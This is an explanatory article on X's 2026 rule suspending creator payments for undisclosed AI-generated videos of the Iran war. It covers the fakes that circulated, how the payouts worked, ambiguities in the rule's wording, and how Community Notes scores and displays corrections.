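# X's rule against paying for undisclosed AI war videos in the 2026 Iran war

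## The war, the fakes and how X paid creators

X, the social network formerly named Twitter, pays some of its users according to the audience their posts draw. On 3 March 2026, four days into the US-Israeli war on Iran, the company added a condition to these payments. Users who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them would lose their payments for 90 days, or permanently after a second violation. Their posts and accounts could stay up. This kind of penalty, which stops an account from earning but not from posting, is usually called demonetization.

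X paid creators through a programme called Creator Revenue Sharing. It opened the programme in July 2023, according to Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators*, and replaced it with Original Content Rewards in September 2026. For the rule's first six months, then, X was paying creators by the view. The effect of threatening that income depends on what that spring's fakes were and how much money one could earn, which is less obvious than most coverage of the rule suggested.

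### The first week of the war

The strikes began on Saturday 28 February 2026 and that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior figures. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. The same day, an attack on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, many of them children, according to *AI on the frontlines* from the EBU, the alliance of Europe's public broadcasters. On Sunday 1 March the Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language daily, posted a fake satellite picture of a wrecked American base. On Tuesday 3 March Iranian fire hit a US consulate and a US base, and X announced its rule. The war has not ended. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but by early December talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes at a lower intensity, and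 the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

False material appeared immediately and from several sources. Chopra (2026), in *'Narrative war'*, a report for the news agency AFP, described supporters of both sides flooding social media. Pro-Iranian accounts posted old videos to exaggerate the damage from Tehran's missiles, while Iranian opposition outlets pushed the false story that Iran itself had struck the girls' school. Other accounts impersonated senior Iranian leaders. Some of this was state propaganda and some was partisanship, so money was not the only motive.

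The fakes also filled a shortage of verified pictures. In the first hours of a crisis, demand for pictures far exceeds the supply of verified ones, and internet shutdowns inside Iran made the shortage worse by cutting off the people best placed to film what was happening.

### How much of it there was

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, published an analysis on 7 March whose figures many other outlets repeated. MEA Tech Watch's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators monetise synthetic conflict content* (2026) reported from that analysis that fabricated videos and satellite images of the war had together drawn hundreds of millions of views. One clip, of missiles striking Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Another clip, generated entirely by AI, showed a crowd watching the Burj Khalifa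 in Dubai burn.

A Belgian fact-checker whose work EBU collected thought an older AI model had made the Burj Khalifa clip, because the debris and smoke plume looked cartoonish. But Iranian strikes had hit Dubai, and real videos of smoke near the tower were circulating at the same time, so viewers who had seen those videos had some reason to believe the fire was real.

The satellite images were a newer sort of fake. The Tehran Times picture was a "before vs after" pair that supposedly showed American radar equipment in Qatar "completely destroyed". Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain, from about a year earlier. An AFP report in the Taipei Times explained that a row of cars gave the fake away, because they were parked in exactly the same positions in the authentic photograph and the supposed aftermath. The image still drew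 millions of views in several languages. A second image purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted silhouette of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. It had gibberish where the map coordinates should have been.

"Hundreds of millions" is a loose figure, and it counts views, so a person who scrolled past ten copies of the Tel Aviv clip added ten to it. It also covers the whole internet, not just X. The only figure for X alone comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. Chopra reported that by 4 March, visuals that made Iran look more menacing than the evidence warranted had passed 21.9 million views on X. This much smaller count does not really conflict with the first, because NewsGuard covered one platform, one slant and less than a week. Its count also seems to include video-game clips alongside AI images.

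Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote on 4 March that the war "might have already broken the record" for AI-generated images and videos going viral in a conflict. He checks such material every day, but nobody keeps a count from past wars against which to test his claim.

Data from Community Notes provide a rougher measure that also covers earlier periods. Volunteers write and rate these notes, which are corrections that may appear under posts on X, and X makes all of the data public. The think tank Brookings searched the notes for words connected with AI and found more than 5,000 such notes since the start of the war, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. Their share of all notes rose from 1.5% around the 2024 US election to 7 to 8% in the two months before the study.

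Those percentages cover notes on every subject, not just the war. The search terms included "bot" and "bots", which will have picked up complaints about automated accounts that have nothing to do with generated video. A note also records a volunteer's suspicion, which may be wrong. Brookings points out that people also dismiss real footage as AI when it is inconvenient to them. A fivefold rise is still hard to explain as noise, but more than nine in ten notes did not mention AI at all.

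### AI-generated material and recycled footage

Much of the rest was recycled footage, meaning real video from another time or place, or video-game footage, presented as the current war. AFP's Marisha Goldhamer gave two typical cases in CP24's *Misinformation, AI images related to Iran conflict spreading online* (2026). One post presented 2017 footage from Ukraine as an explosion at an Israeli nuclear facility, and another presented a video-game sequence as a strike by an Iranian plane. A clip that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh was filmed in the city, but it showed an earlier car accident.

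Passing off video game footage as real war footage is an old habit. 404 Media (2026) recalled that the same three clips from the military simulation game Arma 3 had circulated at the start of every new conflict for a decade, and that the government of Pakistan once shared footage from the game. Posters used filters to lower the resolution of such recordings so that they would pass for phone video. New fakes have since become much easier to make. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, said in Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* that work that once needed professional video production now takes minutes, and that the barrier to making convincing synthetic footage of a conflict "has essentially collapsed".

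Both kinds of fake do the same harm to viewers, so *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, covers them side by side. But they differ in two ways that matter here.

X's rule covered only AI-generated videos, so it gave the company no grounds to suspend the person who posted the footage of the Ukrainian explosion.

Recycled footage and fully generated video also differ in how they can be detected. Recycled footage has an original, which a reverse image search can often find (though NewsGuard found that Google's tool was adding inaccurate AI summaries to fabricated and misleading pictures of the war). A fully generated video has no original, so a checker has to look for physical mistakes in the picture or for traces left by the AI tool. These traces can include a watermark, which is a visible or hidden mark that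 the tool places in the image or video itself, and provenance metadata, which is data attached to a file that records which tool made or edited it. AFP identified the picture of the bombed silhouette through SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to what they produce.

Some items fit neither description neatly. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The footage was real, but AI had generated the voice. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that some of the doctored satellite images looked manually edited, with signs of damage pasted onto an ordinary photograph. The Tehran Times picture was a still image, made by altering a real one with AI.

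### How a post earned money

Creator Revenue Sharing did not pay everyone. An account had to meet five conditions, which X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* help page still listed in autumn 2026:

1. A paid subscription: Premium, or one of the two versions for businesses and organizations. The cheapest individual plan, Basic, did not qualify, according to Roboin's *What are the requirements for monetization on X (Twitter)?* (2026), a web developer's guide dated 2 March, the day before the rule.
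2. At least 5 million organic impressions in the previous three months. An impression is one view of a post, and "organic" excludes views that someone bought through advertising. The threshold works out at about 55,000 views a day.
3. At least 500 verified followers, meaning followers who themselves have a badge that comes with a paid subscription.
4. Residence in a supported country. The autumn 2026 list includes Bangladesh, India, Israel and the Gulf states. Neither Iran nor Pakistan is on it.
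5. Compliance with X's user agreement.

The two numerical thresholds are well supported for March 2026, when Roboin and the Indian news site ThePrint, in *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026), both reported the same figures. X had earlier raised the requirement to 2,000 verified followers, as Social Media Today reported, and evidently lowered it again.

A user who met the conditions still had to apply, prove their identity and connect an account for receiving the money. Under the terms that Roboin described, an approved account kept earning even if its audience later fell below the threshold, unless X suspended it for breaking the rules. One very good quarter could therefore qualify an account to earn for much longer.

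The account's earnings then depended on verified impressions, meaning views by paying subscribers. In an early version of the programme, X based payouts on the advertisements that verified users saw among the replies to a post, and it later switched to verified users' engagement. At the start of 2026, X announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that payouts would now depend on verified impressions in the Home timeline, a user's main feed, and that it had more than doubled the pool of money for creators.

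Some of these views counted more than others. X did not give the weights, but it told creators that a view from a subscriber to Premium+, the top plan, might be worth more than one from a Basic subscriber, and that different formats might be weighted differently.

The word "pool" suggests how the sum worked, though X has not published a formula. If the company set aside a fixed amount for each period and divided it by audience, then

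payout = pool × (a creator's weighted verified impressions ÷ all participants' weighted verified impressions).

On that reading, the amount X paid per view varied with the size of the pool and with everyone else's traffic. A wartime surge in visitors would have shifted money towards people posting about the war and away from those posting about other subjects, but would not by itself have increased X's total payout.

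X paid creators every two weeks. On 2 March, Roboin reported a minimum payment of 10 dollars, with smaller sums carried over to the next payment. A later version of X's own page gives the minimum as 30 dollars. The 10 dollar minimum was presumably in force when the rule appeared.

Payment under this arrangement did not depend on where a video came from. Users could earn money even if they were "regurgitating someone else's content", as Digiday put it. Each eligible account that uploaded the Tel Aviv clip again could earn from its own copy without having generated anything, which helps explain the 300 posts of the clip.

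Twitter's blue check once showed that an account belonged to the person or institution it named. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone who subscribed got the check, so the accounts that could earn money from a fake also carried a badge that many people still read as a sign of reliability. 404 Media described one such account, whose video of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem was shared thousands of times. The video carried a Community Note, and the account remained eligible for payment.

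### What a viral fake was worth

Graham estimated that X paid 8 to 12 dollars per million verified impressions. This is an outsider's estimate, because X publishes neither the rate nor the number of people in the programme.

If a fake video got 10 million views, more than most of the war's fakes can have had, and a tenth of those views came from verified users, its poster would earn about 8 to 12 dollars for the million verified impressions. The one-tenth share is an assumption, because X does not release the true figure. The lower end of that range would not have reached the minimum payout.

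The result is so small that the rate is worth checking. Fortune (2024) collected some creators' disclosed earnings after Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, announced that a single video on X had earned him 263,000 dollars. One creator, Lacy, replied with a total of 102.57 dollars for 30 million impressions. Light, who posts on behalf of clients, reported 3 to 10 cents per thousand views. These figures count views of any kind, so the table converts Graham's estimate to the same basis.

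| Source of the rate | Dollars per million views | Earnings from 10 million views |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's estimate, if a tenth of views are verified | 0.80 to 1.20 | 8 to 12 dollars |
| Lacy, January 2024 | 3.42 | 34 dollars |
| Light's clients, January 2024 | 30 to 100 | 300 to 1,000 dollars |
| Donaldson's video, January 2024 | about 1,680 | about 16,800 dollars |

Donaldson's figure is best left aside because his was a long video by one of the most famous people on the internet, and Light told Fortune he was certain that X had made sure of a good payout. The other two figures are individuals' reports, not a sample, and date from the older method based on advertisements. But both are higher than Graham's estimate, one by a factor of at least 25, and X has since enlarged the pool. An estimate of $10 for a fake with ten million views may well be too low, though more than $1,000 looks unlikely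 for an ordinary account.

Graham also called the programme "a money printer", but at his own rate the fakes would have earned little. The estimates here use 500 million views as a stand-in for BBC Verify's "hundreds of millions", and generously assume that every view happened on X and every post came from an account in the programme. If a tenth of the views were verified, all the fakes together would have earned 400 to 600 dollars, shared among everyone who posted them. If every viewer had been a paying subscriber, the total would have been 4,000 to 6,000 dollars. Light's rates give 15,000 to 50,000 dollars, which is a substantial sum for a handful of people but very little for several hundred.

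So the phrase is wrong about what one hit brings in at Graham's rate, and a stretch at the other rates. It describes the costs better. When a clip takes minutes to make, or seconds to copy, almost all of the income is profit, and posters earn more by posting more. Someone who posts thirty clips a day does not need any of them to reach 10 million views. One person can also use many accounts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, reported that a man in Pakistan was running 31, all of them hacked. It is unclear how he would have collected the money, since Pakistan is not on X's later list of supported countries.

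X pays in dollars, and ThePrint noted that this makes the programme most attractive in countries where a dollar goes far. A monthly payment slightly larger than the subscription fee would mean little in New York but could be worth an evening's work elsewhere.

A hit could also benefit its poster beyond its own payout. The programme's entry threshold of 5 million impressions counted all organic views, verified or not, so the same 10-million-view fake that earned its poster perhaps ten dollars would have met it twice over. For an account still outside the programme, that was probably worth more than the ten dollars. The hit might also bring followers, who would see the account's next post and could buy subscriptions to the account, from which X took no cut.

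X published no rate, so people deciding in the first days of March whether to upload a video of a burning skyscraper had little except stories of past payouts to judge what they might earn. The best-known payout in the programme's history was Donaldson's 263,000 dollars.

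## What the rule says and what it leaves out

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the rule on 3 March in a seven-sentence post, which 404 Media reproduced in full. Bier began with the reasons, writing that X wanted to keep its timeline authentic and "prevent manipulation of the program", that people need reliable information in wartime, and that AI has made misleading content trivial to produce. Bier then set out the offence and the penalties in two sentences, explained in another how X expected to learn of violations, and ended by promising further refinements.

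The day after X announced the rule, it was not yet in the platform's official guidelines, according to *X requires AI labeling for war videos*, a report by the German technology site heise online. X later added it to the help page for Creator Revenue Sharing, effective 3 March. That version has the same offence and the same 90-day penalty but includes nothing about detection. X also warns there that it may adjust the policy "as the armed conflict situation evolves".

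### What Bier's wording covers

The penalty applies only to accounts in Creator Revenue Sharing. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) describes the policy as "notably narrow", partly for this reason. An account outside the program can use undisclosed AI war videos to reach the 5 million impressions it needs to join, and Bier announced no penalty for that. The rule probably doesn't affect Iranian state media either, since Iran is not on X's later list of countries where it pays creators.

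A user breaks the rule by posting "AI-generated videos of an armed conflict" without a disclosure. Heise online pointed out that Bier did not define an armed conflict. The phrase avoids an argument about whether the fighting in Iran was legally a war; Engadget noted that the United States has not formally declared one since 1942. Read naturally, the phrase also covers other conflicts, so an undisclosed AI video of fighting in Ukraine would break the rule too. The help page makes this slightly less clear by referring to "the armed conflict situation", which could suggest a single war. Neither Bier's wording nor the help page makes clear whether the rule covers videos of an invented war, or of a riot in a country at war.

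The word "videos" matters more, because the sentence that creates the offence covers only videos, although Bier complained about misleading "content" in general. Some press accounts described the rule more broadly. In *Briefing*, the weekly newsletter of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) called it a policy on "unlabeled AI-generated war content", and the posts they examined to see how it might work included synthetic images of Khamenei's corpse. Tress, in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* in the Times of Israel, noticed that Bier had not mentioned photos.

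X would learn of violations either from "any post with a Community Note" or from metadata or "other signals" that AI tools leave. Taken literally, the first condition covers any note, including one that corrects only a video's date, or one that volunteers have proposed but not yet rated highly enough for X to display. Mantzarlis presumed that X would act only on displayed notes. Bier's phrase "flagged to us" suggests that somebody at X then looks at the post, but he did not say who decides or what standard they apply. Users who think X has made a mistake can appeal through the help centre.

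A user loses 90 days of payments for a first violation and all future payments for "subsequent violations". Bier did not explain how X counts violations. If someone posts thirty fakes before hearing from X, that may be one violation or thirty, and if it is thirty, the user has permanently lost payments. The rule applied "starting now", so fakes posted in the first three days of the war presumably did not count, even if they stayed up and kept drawing views.

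X probably did not need a new rule to stop paying these accounts. On its help page, X reserves the right to revoke anyone's participation "at its sole discretion" for business, financial or legal reasons. If that term already applied in March, as seems likely, the new rule added a fixed penalty that X announced in advance.

### How a poster discloses

Bier asked for "a disclosure that it was made with AI" but did not say what form it should take. A plain sentence in the caption would seem to be enough, but it is less clear whether a mark inside the video is. X already watermarks images and videos from Grok, its own chatbot, so a user who posts a Grok video has not obviously "added" a disclosure.

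The most direct way to disclose AI use is X's "Made with AI" label, which appears as text under the post. Users can tap a flag icon while writing a post and switch the label on, or open the menu of an existing post and choose "Add content disclosure". EMARKETER's *X adds paid partnership labels for creators* describes both options for the paid partnership label, which X introduced at the same time, and Roboin Blog (2026) gives the same steps for the AI label. Roboin Blog also noted that the label was not mandatory and that X had given no official guidance on when to use it. Labelling was therefore voluntary, except that a creator in the payment programme who posted an AI war video without a disclosure could lose three months' income.

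Reports conflict about when the label became available. Nima Owji, a researcher who looks for unreleased features in apps, posted on 22 February that X was working on it. On 3 March, BuzzInContent (2026), an Indian trade site, described X as still preparing to introduce it. Engadget's report on the rule also described X as testing the label, with no release date. But Ngugi (2026), in *X Rolls Out "Made with AI" Label for Content Creators*, reported on 2 March that the rollout was under way, and The News Minute's *X to suspend revenue sharing for users posting undisclosed AI war videos* describes the label as recently introduced.

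The earlier date has better support. Roboin Blog's *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean* (2026) went online at 18:17 UTC on 2 March, with a screenshot of the label in X's posting screen. Engadget credited its information to Social Media Today, which had described an unfinished feature in February. X's announcement probably added to the confusion. Roboin Blog's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) shows that on 1 March X's account for creators said it was rolling out content disclosures, "starting with the 'Paid Partnership' label", and did not mention AI. A reporter who checked only that post would have concluded that the AI label was not yet available.

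So at least some users could label a video the day before Bier announced the rule. Ngugi described a rollout in progress, so others may have had to wait, but they could still type "AI-generated" in the caption.

A poster may also be able to disclose late. Before the rule, the businessman Grant Cardone shared an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. Bier invited him to label it, and Cardone ignored him, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis. The invitation suggests that Bier would have accepted a late label. If X still accepts them, a poster can leave a war video unlabeled for the first day, when it gets most of its views, and disclose only when somebody complains.

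By 24 March X had started adding the label to some posts itself. Roboin Blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) found that users could remove a label they had set but not one that X had set. The tests used images, so they don't show how X treated videos. Automatic labels don't fit the rule neatly, because viewers see a disclosure that the poster never made. It would be odd for X to penalize someone whose post it had already labelled, but Bier did make the poster responsible for disclosure.

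### X's older rules

Bier's announcement dealt only with payments to creators. He did not say that X would remove undisclosed videos, suspend anyone from the platform or show the posts to fewer people. The rule also lets creators keep earning from fake videos if they disclose that they used AI. A creator can post an AI video of missiles over Tel Aviv, caption it as tonight's news and still be paid, as long as the small label underneath is switched on.

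X already had a ban on misleading media that applied to every account, so heise online overstates the gap in X's policies when it says that the great majority of users could keep publishing misleading AI videos "without consequences". Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) prohibited synthetic, manipulated or out-of-context media that might deceive people and lead to harm. X later folded this ban into a broader policy, *Authenticity* (2025), under which it can restrict a post's reach, require the user to delete it or, in severe cases, suspend the account. But the ban covers only media likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm, and X says it may take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether something is misleading.

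heise online may have been close to the truth about what actually happened to people. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2024), which state law required, covers the last three months of 2023, when the war in Gaza was new and fakes about it were common. In that time X removed four posts under the ban and labelled 2,659, while it removed more than 616,000 posts for abuse and harassment. Users could not report a post as synthetic media, so X's staff and systems had to find such posts themselves.

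The same filing records that X withdrew its Crisis Misinformation Policy on 5 February 2024. X had defined "misinformation" on a help page that went with the policy, and afterwards its terms contained no definition. Against this background, Free Malaysia Today's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026), an AFP report, called the new rule "a notable pivot" for a company that had largely tried to drop its misinformation policies as censorship.

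X had tied payments to accuracy before this rule. On 29 October 2023 Elon Musk announced that any post corrected by Community Notes would be ineligible for a share of revenue, to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism". Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*, linked the change to pressure from the European Commission, which had just opened an inquiry into X under the EU's Digital Services Act. Musk dismissed the worry that volunteers would use notes to take money from people they disliked, arguing that the code and data were public, so any attempt would be "immediately obvious".

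X presumably still applied Musk's rule in March 2026, since the successor programme also excludes posts with a helpful note, according to its help page, *Original Content Rewards Program*. Musk's rule covers any subject and any medium, including photos and recycled footage, but the user loses only what the corrected post would have earned. Bier's rule covers only undisclosed AI war videos, but takes away everything the account earns for 90 days, including income from its honest posts.

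Suppose an account earns 50 dollars a fortnight and posts a fake that would bring in another 10. Under Musk's rule, a helpful note takes away the 10 dollars. This leaves the user financially no worse off than if they had never posted the fake, and they still earn from any other fakes that escape a note. Under Bier's rule, the same user loses a little over six fortnightly payments, or about 320 dollars. The penalty grows with the account's regular income, so an established creator risks far more than someone who bought a subscription last month to try to make money from the war. A suspended account can still post and gain followers, then start earning again on day 91 with a larger audience.

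Engadget and heise online both called the March rule X's first requirement for any kind of AI disclosure. That is correct in the strict sense of "requirement". The older ban already allowed people to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways", which gave them a reason to say that a video was fake, but they could post a harmless AI clip without comment and break no rule. Since March, posting an AI war video without disclosing that it is AI-made has been a violation, even if it misleads no one.

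### Seven cases

The table applies both the March rule and the older ban to seven posts by an account in the payment programme. Only the satire carries a disclosure. The answers on the ban assume that the post could cause the kind of confusion or harm that X requires for the ban to apply.

| Post | Does the March rule apply? | Does the ban on misleading media apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI video of a burning embassy | Yes | Yes |
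| AI photo of captured soldiers | No | Yes |
| Real war footage altered with AI | Unclear | Yes, if the change alters its meaning |
| Video-game footage presented as real | No | Yes |
| AI satire with a label | No | No, unless it still deceives |
| Someone else's AI fake, uploaded again | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else's AI fake, shared with the repost button | Probably not | Probably |

The embassy video is the sort of post Bier had in mind. If the caption blamed an Iranian drone, the poster could not reasonably object that an embassy can burn for reasons unrelated to a war.

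The photo of captured soldiers may deceive just as many people, but Bier's wording does not cover it. In a comparable case Tress reported, journalists, elected officials and Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur for the Palestinians, shared AI-generated photos of the bodies of Iranian girls. Albanese defended the post by saying "The picture is not the issue: the facts are." The March rule would not have penalized even an account that X was paying for posting such a picture. The boundary is also easy to cross by accident. Read literally, the rule covers an AI photo with a slow zoom and music, because that is a video file, but not a screenshot from an AI video.

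Altered footage is the hardest case, because Bier did not say how much AI it takes to make a video "AI-generated". Adding a missile to an empty sky is probably enough, while sharpening a dark phone recording hardly seems to be. The Netanyahu address in Farsi, which has real pictures and an AI voice, is somewhere in between, and a man talking to a camera may not count as a video "of an armed conflict". X's ban on misleading media is more precise, expressly mentioning new video frames, overdubbed audio and modified subtitles, and Roboin Blog describes the "Made with AI" label as meant for content that someone created or edited with AI. If Bier had written "created or edited", most of the doubt would disappear, but the rule would also cover the sharpened phone recording.

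A clip from Arma 3 is computer-generated, but people do not normally call a game recording AI-generated, and the March rule does not cover it. Social Media Today noted that Bier was targeting AI content, not misinformation in general. The clip could still attract a Community Note, which on Bier's wording would flag it to X, and X would then have to conclude that no AI was involved. Under Musk's rule, the poster would lose the earnings from that clip but keep the rest. X can also treat the clip as out-of-context media under its older ban and may delete it, so on paper the poster is more at risk of having the clip removed than of getting a 90-day suspension.

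Satirical war videos comply with the rule if they are labeled as AI-made, but unlabeled ones get no special protection, because Bier made no exception for jokes and did not require any intent to deceive. Many satirists on X run accounts with a parody label, which X's authenticity policy requires of anyone who imitates a real person or organization. It is unclear whether X would accept that label as disclosure, since it describes only the account. A reader could know that an account was a parody without knowing that its video of a sinking aircraft carrier was made with AI.

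Copies matter more than the other cases because so many of the war's fakes were copies. Bier wrote about users who "post" AI-generated videos, so the rule applies equally to the person who generated a fake and to someone who downloads it and uploads it again, even if that person believed it was real. This is harsh on people who were fooled, but X would have found it almost impossible to apply a rule that required proving what each poster knew. A disclosure on the original doesn't cover the copy, because users set the "Made with AI" label post by post and whoever uploads the file again has to add their own.

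The repost button is different because it shows the original post to more people without creating a new upload. The natural reading is that only the original poster has posted the video. Quote posts, in which a user adds a comment above someone else's post, are less clear. A quote post is a separate post with its own view count, but the video appears inside it. An account that wanted to earn from a fake without uploading it could quote it with "Is this real?" and have a fair argument that it hadn't broken the rule.

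### Reactions to the announcement

Sarah Rogers, a senior official at the US State Department, welcomed the rule as "a great complement" to Community Notes. She said the notes already reduce the reach, and therefore the earnings, of posts that volunteers mark as inaccurate. Silverman and Mantzarlis, who reported her comment, called the hypocrisy "bewildering". Musk and the Trump administration had repeatedly attacked measures against disinformation as censorship, and Rogers herself had helped restrict travel to the United States for five people who study disinformation or help to regulate platforms.

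X can partly answer this. A company can refuse to delete a video and also refuse to pay for it without contradicting itself, and Musk had tied payments to accuracy more than two years earlier. Rogers's position is harder to defend on these grounds, because the travel restrictions applied to people whose work included identifying false material, and she was praising X's volunteers for doing the same thing. Silverman and Mantzarlis complained about the reversal but judged the policy itself "a step in the right direction".

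Others were divided over how much it would achieve. Just after the rule came into force, Tress wrote that it would "effectively disincentivize" people from spreading fake war footage. That prediction fits what Bier told users, that in nearly all the cases X had found, the people behind the fakes were "looking to game monetization" and did not seem to care about the politics. Social Media Today was more cautious, since governments also spread false claims on X and do not do it for the payouts. It added that X had been less strict about other AI fakes, such as the images in which Grok had undressed real people.

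404 Media thought X's choice of method "gives the game away", because the company was leaving its users to do the policing and the 90-day suspension was from the payment programme, not from the site.

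## Community Notes as a trigger for the penalty

404 Media was right that X was leaving much of the policing to its users. Unless an AI tool has left traces that X can read, X learns of a violation only when a volunteer notices the video and writes a note. Other volunteers then have to approve the note before the public sees it. X built this system to add context to posts, so it is an awkward way to catch people who break a payment rule. Notes that are displayed usually have broad agreement, but most notes, including many accurate ones, never appear publicly.

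### From proposal to display

Contributors who have earned the right to write notes can propose one on any post. They mark the post as potentially misleading or not misleading, explain why and link to sources. At first only other contributors see the proposal. They rate it "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and X's software turns the ratings into a status. A helpful note appears under the post for everybody. A note that raters reject becomes "not helpful", and the rest stay in a queue called "needs more ratings".

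The software can score a note after five ratings, but in practice a note needs about ten before it can earn helpful status, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team. According to X's technical documentation from March 2025, X also holds every note for at least 30 extra minutes to gather more ratings, and for up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note would soon lose its helpful status.

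A note's status can still change after the note is displayed. It locks after two weeks, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), a study of notes that AI drafts and people then help revise.

### How the software scores a note

Counting votes would not work well, because contributors take sides. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that they tended to rate notes from their own political camp as helpful and to mark the other camp's posts as misleading. An early version of the system required only that 84% of ratings be "helpful", a threshold an organized group could reach.

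Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper named after the programme's original title, described the replacement. Their model treats a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating from four parts:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's own leniency.
- iₙ is the note's own term, meaning how helpful people find it after the model has allowed for everything else.
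- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

Nobody tells the software what anyone's viewpoint is. It estimates all these values together, from the record of who rated what, by making the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

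The last two parts penalize large values, and the penalty on the note's own term, iₙ, is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible, and iₙ reflects only what remains. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40 and rejected it if iₙ was −0.08 or below.

Suppose two notes each receive ten ratings, eight helpful and two not. All raters are equally lenient, each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and μ is 0.3. All the +1 raters rate Note A helpful and all the −1 raters rate it not helpful, while Note B gets the same share of helpful ratings from each side.

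| | Helpful ratings, +1 side | Helpful ratings, −1 side | fₙ | iₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Stays in the queue |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 | X displays it |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings exactly. Most of the note's support comes from viewpoint, so its own term is only 0.2. For Note B, viewpoint has no effect, so the model attributes the whole surplus to the note itself. Eight votes out of ten are therefore enough for Note B but not for Note A. The table leaves out the penalties, which would lower both scores a little without changing either result.

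Separating ideology from quality was still the core of the system in 2026. De and colleagues ran X's published code on the entire record of notes up to 5 May, and *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the same separation. X has revised the surrounding rules many times, so the 0.40 threshold is best read as the 2022 figure. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

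The single viewpoint number may not fit a war in the Middle East well. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the number corresponds closely to left and right in politics, but people's sympathies for Iran or Israel do not divide neatly that way. A note could win support from left and right even if nearly everyone who favours Iran rejects it. X also runs models for particular topics, which may correct some of this.

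### The case for requiring agreement

Wojcik and colleagues tested the approach on Twitter users who were not contributors, showing some only a potentially misleading post and others the same post with a note. In the April 2022 survey, notes selected by the model made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey compared selection methods. Notes chosen by this kind of model reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen under the old 84% rule.

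These surveys measured whether notes persuade people, not whether the notes are true. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. That high accuracy may not carry over to war videos, because volunteers can link to years of medical research on vaccines but may have nothing to link to for a video of an explosion posted that morning.

The other advantage of Community Notes is openness. X publishes its scoring code, the notes and the anonymized ratings, so a creator who loses payments over a note can check how it came to appear. X also says on its help page that its teams cannot edit notes. If X classified war videos itself, without disclosing how, creators could check much less and Musk's critics would have less reason to trust the result.

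Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss good notes rather than show bad ones, because bad notes would damage the programme's reputation. The same caution seems right when somebody's income is at stake, but it lets a lot of fakes through.

### How many war fakes had a displayed note

Silverman and Mantzarlis published the most direct evidence on 6 March. Mantzarlis had searched the Community Notes that were public by the night of Monday 2 March for ones about unlabelled or misleading AI material on the war. He found 11 posts with a helpful note, with more than 36 million views in total. He also found at least 38 proposed notes that lacked the ratings needed for display, on posts with 47 million views.

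About 22% of the notes in his sample had therefore been shown to the public, and the posts they were attached to accounted for about 43% of the views. Those posts averaged over 3 million views, compared with about 1.2 million for the others, which makes sense because a post that more people see will collect ratings sooner.

X announced its rule the day after the sample ends, so the count is a baseline and can't show whether the rule changed anything. The count overstates how well Community Notes detects fakes, because it leaves out every fake on which nobody had proposed a note. Some of the 38 may have received the missing ratings later in the week. The sample also includes still images, which Bier's rule does not cover.

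Mantzarlis observed that every account with a displayed note had a blue check and inferred that they could earn money from the posts. This is slightly overstated, because a blue check is only one of X's five conditions for payment, but accounts whose posts draw millions of views would often meet the audience threshold too.

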